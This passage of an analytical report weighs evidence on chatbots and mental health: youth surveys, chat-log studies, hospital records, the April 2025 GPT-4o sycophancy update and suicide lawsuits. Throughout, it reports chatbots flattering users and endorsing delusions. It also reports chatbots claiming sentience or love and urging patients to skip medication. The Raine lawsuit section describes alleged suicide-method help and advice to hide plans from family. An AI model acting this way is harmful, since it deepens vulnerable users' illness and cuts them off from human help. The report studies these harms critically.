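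Suicidal thoughts are common among teenagers, which makes it harder to tell whether chatbots cause harm. In the Youth Endowment Fund's survey, 12% of teenagers had thought about ending their lives in the past year. If chatbot use had nothing to do with suicidal thoughts, 12% of the 25% who used chatbots for support would still have had them. That is 3% of all teenagers, or more than 100,000 people in England and Wales. Some of them would attempt suicide after talking to a chatbot even if chatbots had never made anyone worse.

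### People who say a chatbot helped

In RAND's second survey, 25% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice found it very helpful and 67% found it somewhat helpful. The only other answer available was "not helpful", so nobody could report that the advice had made things worse. The survey included only about 184 such users, so if chatbots had seriously harmed one in a hundred, we would expect about two harmed users in the sample. McBain and colleagues also warn that people may find advice helpful because it flatters them.

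In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts through Mental Health America, an advocacy group, from 53 American adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. They also interviewed 16 mental health experts. Respondents turned to chatbots because they couldn't reach a professional, or because they feared being judged or burdening other people. Ajmani and colleagues see this as a form of seeking help, which suggests the person is willing to take some positive step. The experts considered contact with another human essential in a crisis, so the researchers argue that a chatbot should calm the person and prepare them to contact someone.

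These accounts are good evidence that chatbots can matter to people in crisis, but they can't show how often chatbots help. The respondents chose to take part, and they could not include anyone who had died by suicide after a chatbot persuaded them to.

Chatbots sometimes direct people to human help. In the 2026 Common Sense survey, 39% of children who had discussed their feelings with AI said a chatbot had told them where to find mental health support. The figure was 48% among those who felt lonely at least sometimes. The survey didn't measure how many of them then contacted anyone.

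Studies of companion apps have reported benefits since at least 2020, including less loneliness and a sense of being heard. Whether a chatbot helps depends partly on what it replaces. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes an experiment in which university students talked to a supportive chatbot, talked to another student or wrote in a journal. Talking to another student reduced loneliness most, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. But a person in distress late at night may have no one else to talk to. Dunn, who worked on the experiment, thinks chatbots may be reasonable for someone starved of company, as potato chips are for someone starved of food. Researchers do not yet know whether chatbots help or harm severely lonely people.

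A chatbot may also help and harm the same person. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt more supported by chatbots were later less lonely but more anxious about social situations, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. The study can't establish that the chatbot caused either change, but it could plausibly have caused both. For example, a shy student may feel better after an evening with a chatbot and find it harder to speak to classmates the next day.

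The people whom chatbots help most and the people whom they harm most may well belong to the same group, because a conversation matters more to someone in crisis than to someone asking for a recipe. Suppose that 1,000 people in crisis use a chatbot, and that 40 of them would attempt suicide without it. The chatbot persuades 15 of those 40 to call a friend or a crisis line instead, but its replies lead ten people outside the 40 to attempt suicide. The total falls from 40 to 35, so the chatbot prevents more attempts than it causes, even in the highest-risk group. If the company barred all 1,000 people from using it, those ten attempts would not happen, but the 15 people it would have persuaded to seek help would attempt suicide.

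## Delusions in clinical records, self-reports and donated chat logs

Severe delusions are too rare for a survey of a thousand people to reveal much about them. Researchers have instead started with people who became ill and looked back at their chatbot use through case reports, accounts sent to a support group, chat logs and hospital records. These sources give far more detail about each person than a survey does. But they mostly leave out users who came to no harm, so they can't show how often chatbot use ends in delusion.

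### How a chatbot could strengthen a delusion

Suppose a man who is anxious and sleeping badly keeps noticing the same number and begins to think it is a message. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) draws on a theory of psychosis in which strong emotion makes people more likely to explain a strange feeling by something outside themselves. The man tells a chatbot about the number, and the chatbot replies that he may be seeing a pattern others miss. The chatbot adds details, perhaps linking the number to ancient history, and he treats them as facts in his next message.

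As the story grows, he spends longer on it each night. He loses sleep, which can itself contribute to mania and psychosis, and he sees less of the friends who might have suggested a more ordinary explanation. He starts the next evening's conversation surer of the message.

In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue that a user's messages shape a chatbot's replies, which in turn shape what the user believes, whereas the influence of a social media feed runs mostly one way.

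Simple arithmetic shows how misleading steady agreement can be. Suppose the man gives his theory a 1% chance at first and assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one. Each agreement then doubles the odds in his mind, from 1 to 99 at the start to 128 to 99 after seven agreements, a probability of 56%. After ten, the probability is 91%. But if the chatbot agrees with true and false theories equally often, its agreement is no evidence, and he should still be at 1%. People don't form delusions by calculating odds, but even someone who reasons carefully can come to believe a false theory by misjudging how readily a chatbot agrees.

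Some steps in this loop are well supported. Chatbots are often sycophantic, and in tests many models have endorsed delusions. Nobody has shown how often the whole loop occurs in real people, or how many of them would have become just as ill without a chatbot. The order of the steps is also uncertain, because a person who is becoming manic sleeps less and talks more anyway.

### Why "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis

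Neither of the main manuals of psychiatric diagnosis, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, lists "AI psychosis". The reported cases also only partly match the usual symptoms of psychosis, which can include delusions, hallucinations, disorganised speech and a loss of motivation. Au Yeung and colleagues compared the reported cases with the manuals and found mainly delusions. Hallucinations were rare, and disorganised speech was not prominent.

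Researchers disagree about how to interpret these users' withdrawal from other people. Tong and colleagues liken it to the withdrawal seen in schizophrenia. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that the users have redirected their social life towards the chatbot rather than lost interest in company.

A formal diagnosis might lead doctors to ask about chatbots more often, and it would give researchers common criteria for counting cases. Au Yeung and colleagues point to gaming disorder, whose inclusion in the ICD-11 drew attention to problem gaming. But most of the evidence is anecdotal, and doctors can already record chatbot use as a contributing factor under existing diagnoses.

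A single label would also cover people whom chatbots have affected in quite different ways. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) describes how the psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors distinguish four roles a chatbot may play. It may be a catalyst, which starts symptoms in someone previously healthy, or an amplifier, which worsens existing symptoms. It may also be a co-author, which develops a harmful story with the user, or simply the object of the delusion. Torous says the cases he and his colleagues see in emergency departments and clinics seem very different from those the press describes.

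### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known increase in sycophancy reached ChatGPT's users almost all at once, through an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began releasing on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished releasing the next day. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and trusted the favourable results of its user trial. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

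OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to an excessive focus on short-term feedback and reports 500 million weekly users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how the updated model endorsed harmful statements.

The update lasted less than a week, which is too short for a good natural experiment, even though the change was sudden and affected so many people. For illustration, suppose that 1 in 10,000 users develop psychosis for the first time in any given year. That is 50,000 people a year, or about 550 in four days. Even if the update had doubled the rate for those four days, the extra 550 cases would have been scattered across hospitals around the world, and no single hospital would have noticed an increase.

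The rollback also didn't end sycophancy, since it restored an earlier version of GPT-4o that could still endorse delusions. In the same month, ChatGPT gained a memory that carried over between chats. OpenAI says this memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a general effect. If delusions became more common after April 2025, the update would be only one possible reason. OpenAI could learn more about the update's effect by checking whether users in its pre-release trial expressed more delusional beliefs with the new version than with the old one.

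### Three patients with different histories

Case reports are the weakest evidence about how often chatbots do harm, because doctors publish the cases that strike them as unusual. But they can show in detail how a chatbot became involved.

Shah and Morrin describe a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He had taken about ten grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, at a recreational event, and then slept for about five hours over six nights. He came to believe that his brain had been perfected, and ChatGPT told him that it was "finally unboxed". When he asked what mania was, the chatbot treated his willingness to ask as a sign that he wasn't manic. He at first refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, citing the chatbot's advice.

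The transcript also contains sensible advice, such as that the patient should get enough sleep and not leave his job without a plan. He later tried the same prompt on another model, which suggested he speak to a doctor.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital after a week without sleep, hearing the voices of ancestors and politicians. Over three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, sometimes for five hours a night. It assured her that a boy returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She had a history of anxiety, depressive symptoms and suicidal thoughts, and mood disorders ran in her family. She had also been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks and probably had a virus. After a depressive episode two months later, doctors diagnosed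 bipolar disorder.

*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already being treated for a first episode of psychosis. He spent several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip his medication. His doctors switched him to long-acting injections and helped him cut back on the chatbot, and his delusions weakened over about three months. The paper calls the account a vignette, so it may not follow a single patient in every detail.

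Each patient had another plausible cause of psychosis: drugs, an emerging bipolar disorder or an existing illness. The teenager's case is the easiest to interpret because the chatbot could have harmed him without strengthening any delusion, by suggesting that he stop taking his antipsychotic. Stopping is likely to make psychosis worse, whoever suggests it.

### 185 reports to a support group

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who say chatbots have harmed them, collected reports through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 of these reports after removing duplicates and those with too little detail. People wrote 95 of them about themselves, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90.

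Pairs of clinicians read each report and recorded what it mentioned. The two kinds of report give rather different pictures:

| Mentioned in the report | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Suspected first mental illness of its kind | 32% | 59% |
| Very intensive chatbot use | 15% | 31% |
| Admission to hospital | 20% | 22% |
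| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 38% | 26% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 55% | not asked |
| Earlier psychotic disorder | 8% | not asked |

We would expect some of the differences between first-hand and second-hand reports. People who still believe a delusion will not report it as one, so relatives mention lost insight more often. Relatives have usually seen less of the conversations, so they mention the chatbot's replies less often. They may also write only about the most serious cases, and four of the second-hand reports describe a suicide.

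Other differences come from the questions on the form. Relatives answered a direct question about whether the person had withdrawn from real-world relationships, and this probably raised the figure for isolation. They also answered one about whether the person had said that the AI was conscious or alive, a belief mentioned in 46% of the second-hand reports and 17% of the first-hand ones.

That belief was the most common theme among the reports with delusions, appearing in 47 of 102. But it isn't necessarily delusional. Au Yeung and colleagues cite a 2026 poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of American adults thought that AI systems were already conscious, and the ICD-11 doesn't count beliefs that are normal in a person's culture as delusions. The clinicians also found it hard to judge whether a report contained delusions. They agreed on 71% of reports, and a third clinician settled the rest.

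Morrin and colleagues counted use as intensive if it filled most waking hours or involved repeated sessions that lasted at least eight hours or through the night. Only 42 of the 185 reports describe such use, but others may have omitted it, so it is unclear whether most of the harm fell on very heavy users. Only 13 of the people were under 18, and the median age was 35.

Most of the 86 reports that give a start date for the harm put it between April and September 2025. This fits the theory that the GPT-4o update or the new memory feature caused harm, but ChatGPT was also gaining users quickly. The form opened in August 2025, so people would have remembered events from around that time best, and they might have recently read about similar cases in the news.

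Everyone who filled in the form believed that a chatbot had done harm, so the reports can't show how common such harm is. Morrin and colleagues call them an early signal, not evidence of causation.

### The chat logs of 19 users

Chat logs are better evidence of what a chatbot wrote than anyone's memory. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, by some of the researchers who later built DelusionEval, analyses 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. Many came through the Human Line Project, some through journalists and others through a public survey. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions, so the study can't measure how often chatbot use leads to delusions.

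A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled each message using 28 categories. It labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking and more than 80% of the chatbots' messages as having at least one marker of sycophancy. When the researchers gave each participant equal weight, the sycophancy figure fell to over 70%, which suggests that a larger share of the replies to the heaviest users were sycophantic.

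One of the markers, restating what the user had just said, appeared in 36% of the chatbots' messages, but it isn't necessarily flattery, since good therapists do it too. The more worrying marker, attributing grand or historic importance to the user or the conversation, appeared in 37.5%. The study has no comparison group of ordinary users, so we don't know how unusual these rates are.

The researchers also tested whether certain messages came before longer conversations. For each message, they counted how many more followed in the same conversation and adjusted for how far through the conversation it came. After a message from either side expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot message that implied sentience, it was more than 50% longer.

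This could mean that declarations of love and sentience keep people talking, which would support the claim that validation leads to longer sessions. But people who are already absorbed in a chatbot may be more likely both to express love and to keep talking. Romantic role-play may also take longer than a question about a recipe. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly preventing a chatbot from making such declarations and seeing whether conversations become shorter.

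The evidence that the chatbots followed the user's lead is clearer. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. But users expressed fewer delusions than usual right after their own romantic messages, which doesn't fit a single loop where affection and delusion always grow together. The researchers describe one group of people who had romantic relationships with the chatbot and another who believed they were making great discoveries with it as a partner.

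One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a living version of one of the characters. Another died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. When participants expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to help 56% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm about 10% of the time.

All of these figures depend on the labelling model, which agreed with the majority of human raters on 78% of the messages they checked. The logs also contain no diagnoses, and only four participants gave their age or sex. The logs can show a delusion growing in a conversation, but not whether the person was ill beforehand.

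### Psychiatric records in Denmark

Hospital records come from doctors who have examined the patient, and they cover people who never thought of contacting a support group. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes how Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients who had received psychiatric care in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT suggested, such as "ChatGBT".

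The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 of the patients. The most common kind of harm was worsened delusions, in 11 patients. Notes on six patients described worse suicidal thoughts or questions to the chatbot about methods of self-injury, and five patients had used chatbots to fixate on calories. Thirty-two patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

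The 38 patients out of 54,000, or 0.07%, don't establish how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients. Doctors in the region don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the notes mention them only when they happened to come up. The search could easily have missed patients who used other products. The 54,000 also include people who had never used a chatbot, and some who were patients before ChatGPT existed. If a third of the patients had used a chatbot, and the notes recorded one case of harm in ten, the rate among users would be 380 out of 18,000, or about 2%. But the true rate could also be lower than 0.07%, because the researchers couldn't establish that chatbots had harmed any of the 38.

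The number of notes about possible harm rose over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to doctors' growing awareness of the technology. He thinks many more cases have gone undetected.

### A cohort in Tennessee

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative records study so far. It searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States between December 2022 and April 2026. Of these, 73 had a diagnosed psychotic disorder and notes that mentioned AI. In 28 of the 73, chatbot use seemed to have worsened the psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and the other 17 had used a chatbot for ordinary things such as recipes.

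Bergson and colleagues report a prevalence of 0.013% (28 of 215,712 patients), which they see as consistent with OpenAI's estimates for psychosis and mania (0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages). The similarity means little, because OpenAI counted signs of illness whatever the cause, while Bergson and colleagues counted patients whose doctors had noted a harmful effect at some point in more than three years. Most of these patients probably had no psychotic disorder. If one in 20 had one, the rate among those with psychosis would be about 0.26%.

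Of the 28 patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of those who used chatbots for ordinary things and 29% of those with delusions about AI alone. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Doctors may also ask more questions when a patient first becomes psychotic, and so be more likely to learn about chatbot use.

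Most of the 17 first-episode patients may already have had some kind of mental health problem. Of all 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, 24 had had outpatient treatment and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. Only three had no history of medication, so at least 14 of the first-episode patients had one, though this history may include treatment for the episode itself.

Bergson and colleagues also sorted the 28 patients by the four chatbot roles that Torous and his co-authors proposed. They judged the chatbot an amplifier in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in none. The remaining case fitted none of the four roles.

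The definition of a catalyst partly explains why chatbots rarely appear to start a psychosis in these records. A catalyst has to start symptoms in someone who was previously healthy, and almost all of these patients had been treated for something. A woman with a history of depression wouldn't count even if a chatbot had caused her first delusion. The absence of co-authors may also reflect what doctors write down, because a short clinical note rarely shows how a story developed over hundreds of messages.

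Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases (86%) after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, which was the last 57% of the study period. But far more people were using chatbots by then, so the timing is weak evidence of any effect of GPT-4o itself.

### New illness, worse illness or new content

Chatbots might cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, worsen an existing illness, or merely supply the subject of a delusion. Each may be true of some patients.

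People have long built delusions around new technology. An account from 1919 describes patients with schizophrenia who believed that a machine was influencing them, in one case through invisible wires attached to the bed. Someone with the same illness today might talk about ChatGPT instead. In Tennessee, delusions about AI without any recorded chatbot use were as common as cases in which a chatbot seemed to have made things worse. So in some cases chatbots probably supply only the content of the delusion, though that can't explain a patient who refuses treatment on a chatbot's advice.

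The evidence best supports the idea that chatbots worsen existing illness. Doctors in Denmark and Tennessee recorded such worsening, two of the case reports describe chatbots discouraging medication, and experiments show that sycophantic replies can shift ordinary opinions. However, nobody compared these patients with similar patients who did not use chatbots, and psychosis often gets worse on its own.

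There is much less evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes the woman who believed she could communicate with her dead brother. Her doctors say the case shows that people with no history of psychosis can develop delusions during immersive chatbot use. That is true, but nobody has a history of psychosis before their first episode. Shah and Morrin add that she already had depression, anxiety and ADHD.

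The timing of heavy use is also hard to interpret. Tong and colleagues report that anxiety, low mood or irritability appear two to four weeks before the first delusions or hallucinations in most cases of psychosis. Since distress often leads people to chatbots, a sudden increase in use shortly before a breakdown may be an early sign of the illness rather than its cause. This explanation fits the 13-year-old's case less well, because her conversations began three months before she went to hospital. But her later bipolar diagnosis suggests that she might have become ill without the chatbot.

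A rise in hospital admissions would not by itself show that chatbots were the cause. HealthDay's *Incidence of psychotic disorders higher in more recent birth cohorts* reports on more than 12 million people in Ontario, Canada. Among those aged 14 to 20, new psychotic disorders became 60% more common between 1997 and 2023. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, near the end of that period. Nobody seems to have published a study that links a change in admissions to chatbots.

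The records suggest that people with earlier mental illness are over-represented among those harmed. About 1% of the people in the Ontario study had a diagnosed psychotic disorder, compared with 8% of those who reported their own harm to the Human Line Project. The groups differ in age and country, but the gap is large. But more than nine in ten of these first-hand reports mention no earlier psychotic disorder, so a company that protected only users with such a diagnosis would have missed most of the people who reported harm.

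How concentrated harm is among people with any psychiatric diagnosis depends on how common such diagnoses are among chatbot users. In the first-hand reports, 55% of people had one. If 20% of all users have a diagnosis, their risk would be about five times that of other users. If 40% do, it would be less than twice as high. These estimates also assume that people with and without a diagnosis are equally likely to report harm, which nobody has checked.

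We know least about the 43 people who reported their own harm and mentioned no earlier diagnosis. Some may have had an undiagnosed illness or a family history that wasn't recorded on the form, and others may have been well. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records, which could show whether the first odd beliefs appeared before or after heavy use began. They could also compare each person's chatbot use in the month before the breakdown with their use six months earlier. That would rule out lasting differences between people, such as family history, as the explanation, though heavy use could still be an early symptom.

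## Suicides described in court filings

Since 2024, families in the United States have sued chatbot companies over relatives who died by suicide. Their court filings are among the most detailed public accounts of how a person used a chatbot before dying. But a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, contains only what the plaintiff's lawyers say they can prove. If the company asks a judge to dismiss the case, the judge normally assumes the allegations are true and considers only whether they would justify a claim. So a case can survive this stage even if its allegations later turn out to be false.

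### A 14-year-old on Character.AI

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. He had used the app for about ten months. Garcia alleged that its characters drew him into emotional and sexual role-play, and that his mental health declined after he started. During those months, a therapist diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder.

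The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 the federal judge declined to treat the output as protected speech at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. In January 2026 the parties announced a settlement, so this case won't establish whether the chatbot contributed to the boy's death.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, by their lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that by March he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT, often past two in the morning, and that two-thirds of his conversations touched on mental health. By the lawyers' count, he mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT gave him information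 about methods, advised him not to confide in his mother and offered to help him write a suicide note.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. The company also said that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used ChatGPT.

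The two sides disagree less about the facts than this suggests. The family's lawyers quote Adam telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, and they accept that ChatGPT sometimes suggested he reach out for help. The two sides' counts are also compatible, since the 1,275 mentions of suicide may include many of the replies that told him to get help. A count of mentions does not separate replies that urge a user to call a crisis line from replies that help a user plan a suicide.

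The lawyers' figures also show how a rate per message can hide a worsening crisis. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems flagged two or three of Adam's messages a week for self-harm in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April. His use grew about as fast, from a few dozen messages a day in January to more than 300 a day in April. On these figures, the number of flagged messages rose about eightfold, but their share of all his messages stayed at roughly 1%.

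Edelson PC blames OpenAI for the increase in use. The firm alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from the content its guidelines told ChatGPT to refuse, and that Adam's use then rose sharply. However, someone whose crisis is worsening may talk to a chatbot more anyway. OpenAI could test the firm's explanation by checking whether other users with suicidal thoughts also began writing much more after the change. The sycophantic update of 24 April 2025 can't have contributed, because Adam had died almost two weeks earlier.

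### Seven suits in one day

On 6 November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Four concern the deaths of a 17-year-old, a 23-year-old, a 48-year-old and a man whose age the lawyers give as 32 in one place and 26 in another. The plaintiffs in the other three, aged 30, 32 and 48, say ChatGPT caused them to develop delusions, and two also allege suicidal thoughts. All seven suits concern GPT-4o.

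The lawyers summarised these cases in a petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). The summaries give ages and alleged injuries, but not hours of use or earlier diagnoses. *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) adds a few details about two of the deaths. The 17-year-old's father says that his son talked to ChatGPT about suicide for a month. The 48-year-old's wife says that he had used ChatGPT for years before he suddenly became convinced that it was sentient. He died four months later.

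In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court grouped twelve cases, including these seven and the Raines', and paused them until a coordinating judge could take over. OpenAI supported the grouping and Adam's father opposed it. The order does not address whether the allegations are true. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

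In another procedural ruling, a federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother. His mother's estate had already sued OpenAI in state court, alleging that ChatGPT had built on Soelberg's delusions about conspiracies against him. Daily Journal (2026) reports that the judge refused OpenAI's request because he doubted that the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one. No jury seems to have decided yet whether a chatbot caused a suicide.

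### Suits by states

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable in order to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, and that it has built protections for younger users that many competitors lack.

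*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the states coordinated these eight suits, have the same lawyers and use large identical passages. The suits are therefore not eight independent investigations that reached the same conclusion.

The states also have different claims to prove. In *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, the Arizona Attorney General's Office presents its case as one about deception over ChatGPT's safety. Florida, the first state to sue OpenAI, made a similar claim in June, accusing the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026). A state may be able to prove that a company misled the public without proving that its chatbot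 caused any particular death. Even if all the states won, we might therefore learn little about how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

### With and without a known history

*OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user's brush with death* (So, 2026) describes the allegations of Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder who sued OpenAI in July 2026 after surviving a suicide attempt. Lines first asked ChatGPT about routine subjects like weightlifting and nutrition. He later told it about his diagnosis and medication, and he was in a manic episode when the conversations turned dangerous. ChatGPT allegedly encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ and, when he called for help, did not refer him to a doctor or a crisis line. Lines says the chatbot made his episode worse, not that it caused his illness.

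Mathias Habib died by suicide at 15. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, describes him as healthy, with no history of mental health problems. It alleges that over three months ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. It also reports that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. The group filed two other suits at the same time for people who say ChatGPT caused them to develop psychosis over several months. Both people are now recovering.

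These four cases have the clearest public accounts of the person's earlier mental health:

| Person | Age | Use of the chatbot | Earlier illness or crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megan Garcia's son | 14 | About ten months | Anxiety and a mood disorder, diagnosed after he started |
| Mathias Habib | 15 | Three months | None, according to his family's lawyers |
| Adam Raine | 16 | Seven months, reaching 3.7 hours a day | Suicidal thoughts since about 11, by his own account |
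| Michael Lines | Adult | Routine questions at first, then use during a manic episode | Bipolar disorder |

Only Adam was clearly a very heavy user with a long history of suicidal thoughts. Mathias's father describes "a few conversations" over three months. If he is right, ChatGPT may have done severe harm without heavy use. Four of the people who died were under 18, including the 17-year-old in the November suits. This doesn't show that minors face a higher risk, because families and lawyers decide which deaths reach a court.

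The claim that someone had no earlier illness is also hard to check, because a teenager may hide distress from everyone. Adam told ChatGPT that nobody else knew about his earlier suicide attempts, and Edelson PC says ChatGPT's role would have stayed hidden if his family had not searched his devices. Without his messages, people might have described him as a healthy boy too. Mathias's complete chat history could show whether he mentioned any distress before the philosophical conversations began, but if he mentioned none, he may have hidden it from ChatGPT as well.

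There is better evidence that long conversations can make a chatbot less safe. The family's lawyers quote a statement OpenAI published on the day the family sued, which says its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". They also cite OpenAI's tests, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions with single prompts and 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The second test may also have used harder messages, so length may not explain the whole drop. But the result fits the experiments by Moore and colleagues, in which adding earlier messages made replies worse.

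### What a full chat log adds

A complaint quotes more of a conversation than a news story can, but still only a tiny part of a log like Adam's. At more than 300 messages a day, he would have sent over 2,000 in a single week, while the complaint quotes a few dozen from seven months. The family's lawyers and OpenAI's lawyers each have good reason to choose the replies that help their case, so one filing could quote 40 alarming replies and the other 40 caring ones, all of them genuine.

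OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) describes the excerpts in the original complaint as selective. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. In December 2025, it reported that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed. OpenAI's count of more than 100 suggestions to seek help is also selective, so the full transcripts would be better evidence than either side's excerpts.

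With a full log, a reader can see what information the chatbot had when it wrote a reply. An answer that looks harmless by itself may be a serious failure if the person disclosed a suicide attempt the day before. The reader can also see whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, which matters in the Habib case because the family alleges that ChatGPT began the philosophical conversations.

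A log that covers several years can also show how a chatbot's replies to the same person changed. Austin Gordon, whose mother sued OpenAI in January 2026, started using ChatGPT in early 2023 and died at 40 in October 2025. Cole reports that when he told ChatGPT he loved it in February 2024, it replied "I appreciate you too." By 2025, after OpenAI had released GPT-4o, it replied "I love you too." The new model may have been more affectionate with everyone, or it may have been responding to earlier affectionate conversations with him. OpenAI could find out by giving both models the same message, with and without his chat history.

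Even a complete chat log leaves out most of a person's life. Adam told ChatGPT that his grandmother and his dog had recently died, but he may not have mentioned other things that mattered as much. OpenAI says its response to the court includes difficult facts about his life circumstances. Investigators would need to interview family and friends and read medical records to learn what else was happening in his life.

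### Whether the person would have lived

A genuine log can prove that a chatbot responded badly and show how the conversation reached that point. One log of a chatbot encouraging suicide refutes any claim that it never does. But even dozens of lawsuits can't show how often chatbots encourage suicide, because nobody knows how many similar cases never reached a court. They also can't show how many suicides chatbots have prevented.

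It is even harder to establish whether a particular person would have lived. The strongest evidence is an exchange described by Edelson PC, in which Adam wrote that he wanted someone to discover his plans and stop him, and ChatGPT urged him to keep them within their conversation. If this account is accurate, ChatGPT discouraged a step that might have saved him. But nobody can know whether his family would have noticed in time, or whether he would have survived a later crisis.

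Plaintiffs in American civil cases don't need certainty. They generally have to show that their account of the cause is more likely than not. Data on many users could help with this. If using a chatbot multiplies a group's risk of suicide by r, then among users in that group who die by suicide

share of deaths caused by the chatbot = (r − 1) / r

If r is 1.5, the chatbot caused a third of the deaths; if r is 2, half; and if r is 4, three quarters. The formula counts only additional deaths, so it leaves out people who would have died anyway but whose deaths the chatbot brought forward. It also assumes the chatbot saved nobody in the group. No one has measured r for any chatbot, and it probably varies widely between users.

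An earlier illness makes it harder to attribute a death to the chatbot, but it may also make the chatbot more dangerous. Suppose chatbot use raises suicides from 100 to 200 per 100,000 among people with a history of suicidal thoughts, and from 1 to 10 per 100,000 among people without one. The chatbot would then cause half of the deaths in the first group and 90% of those in the second. A death in the second group would be much easier to attribute to the chatbot, but the first group would have 100 extra deaths per 100,000 people and the second only nine. Adam's history is a reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused his death, but it does not make ChatGPT safer for other people with a similar history.

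## Why lawsuits and news reports are a biased sample

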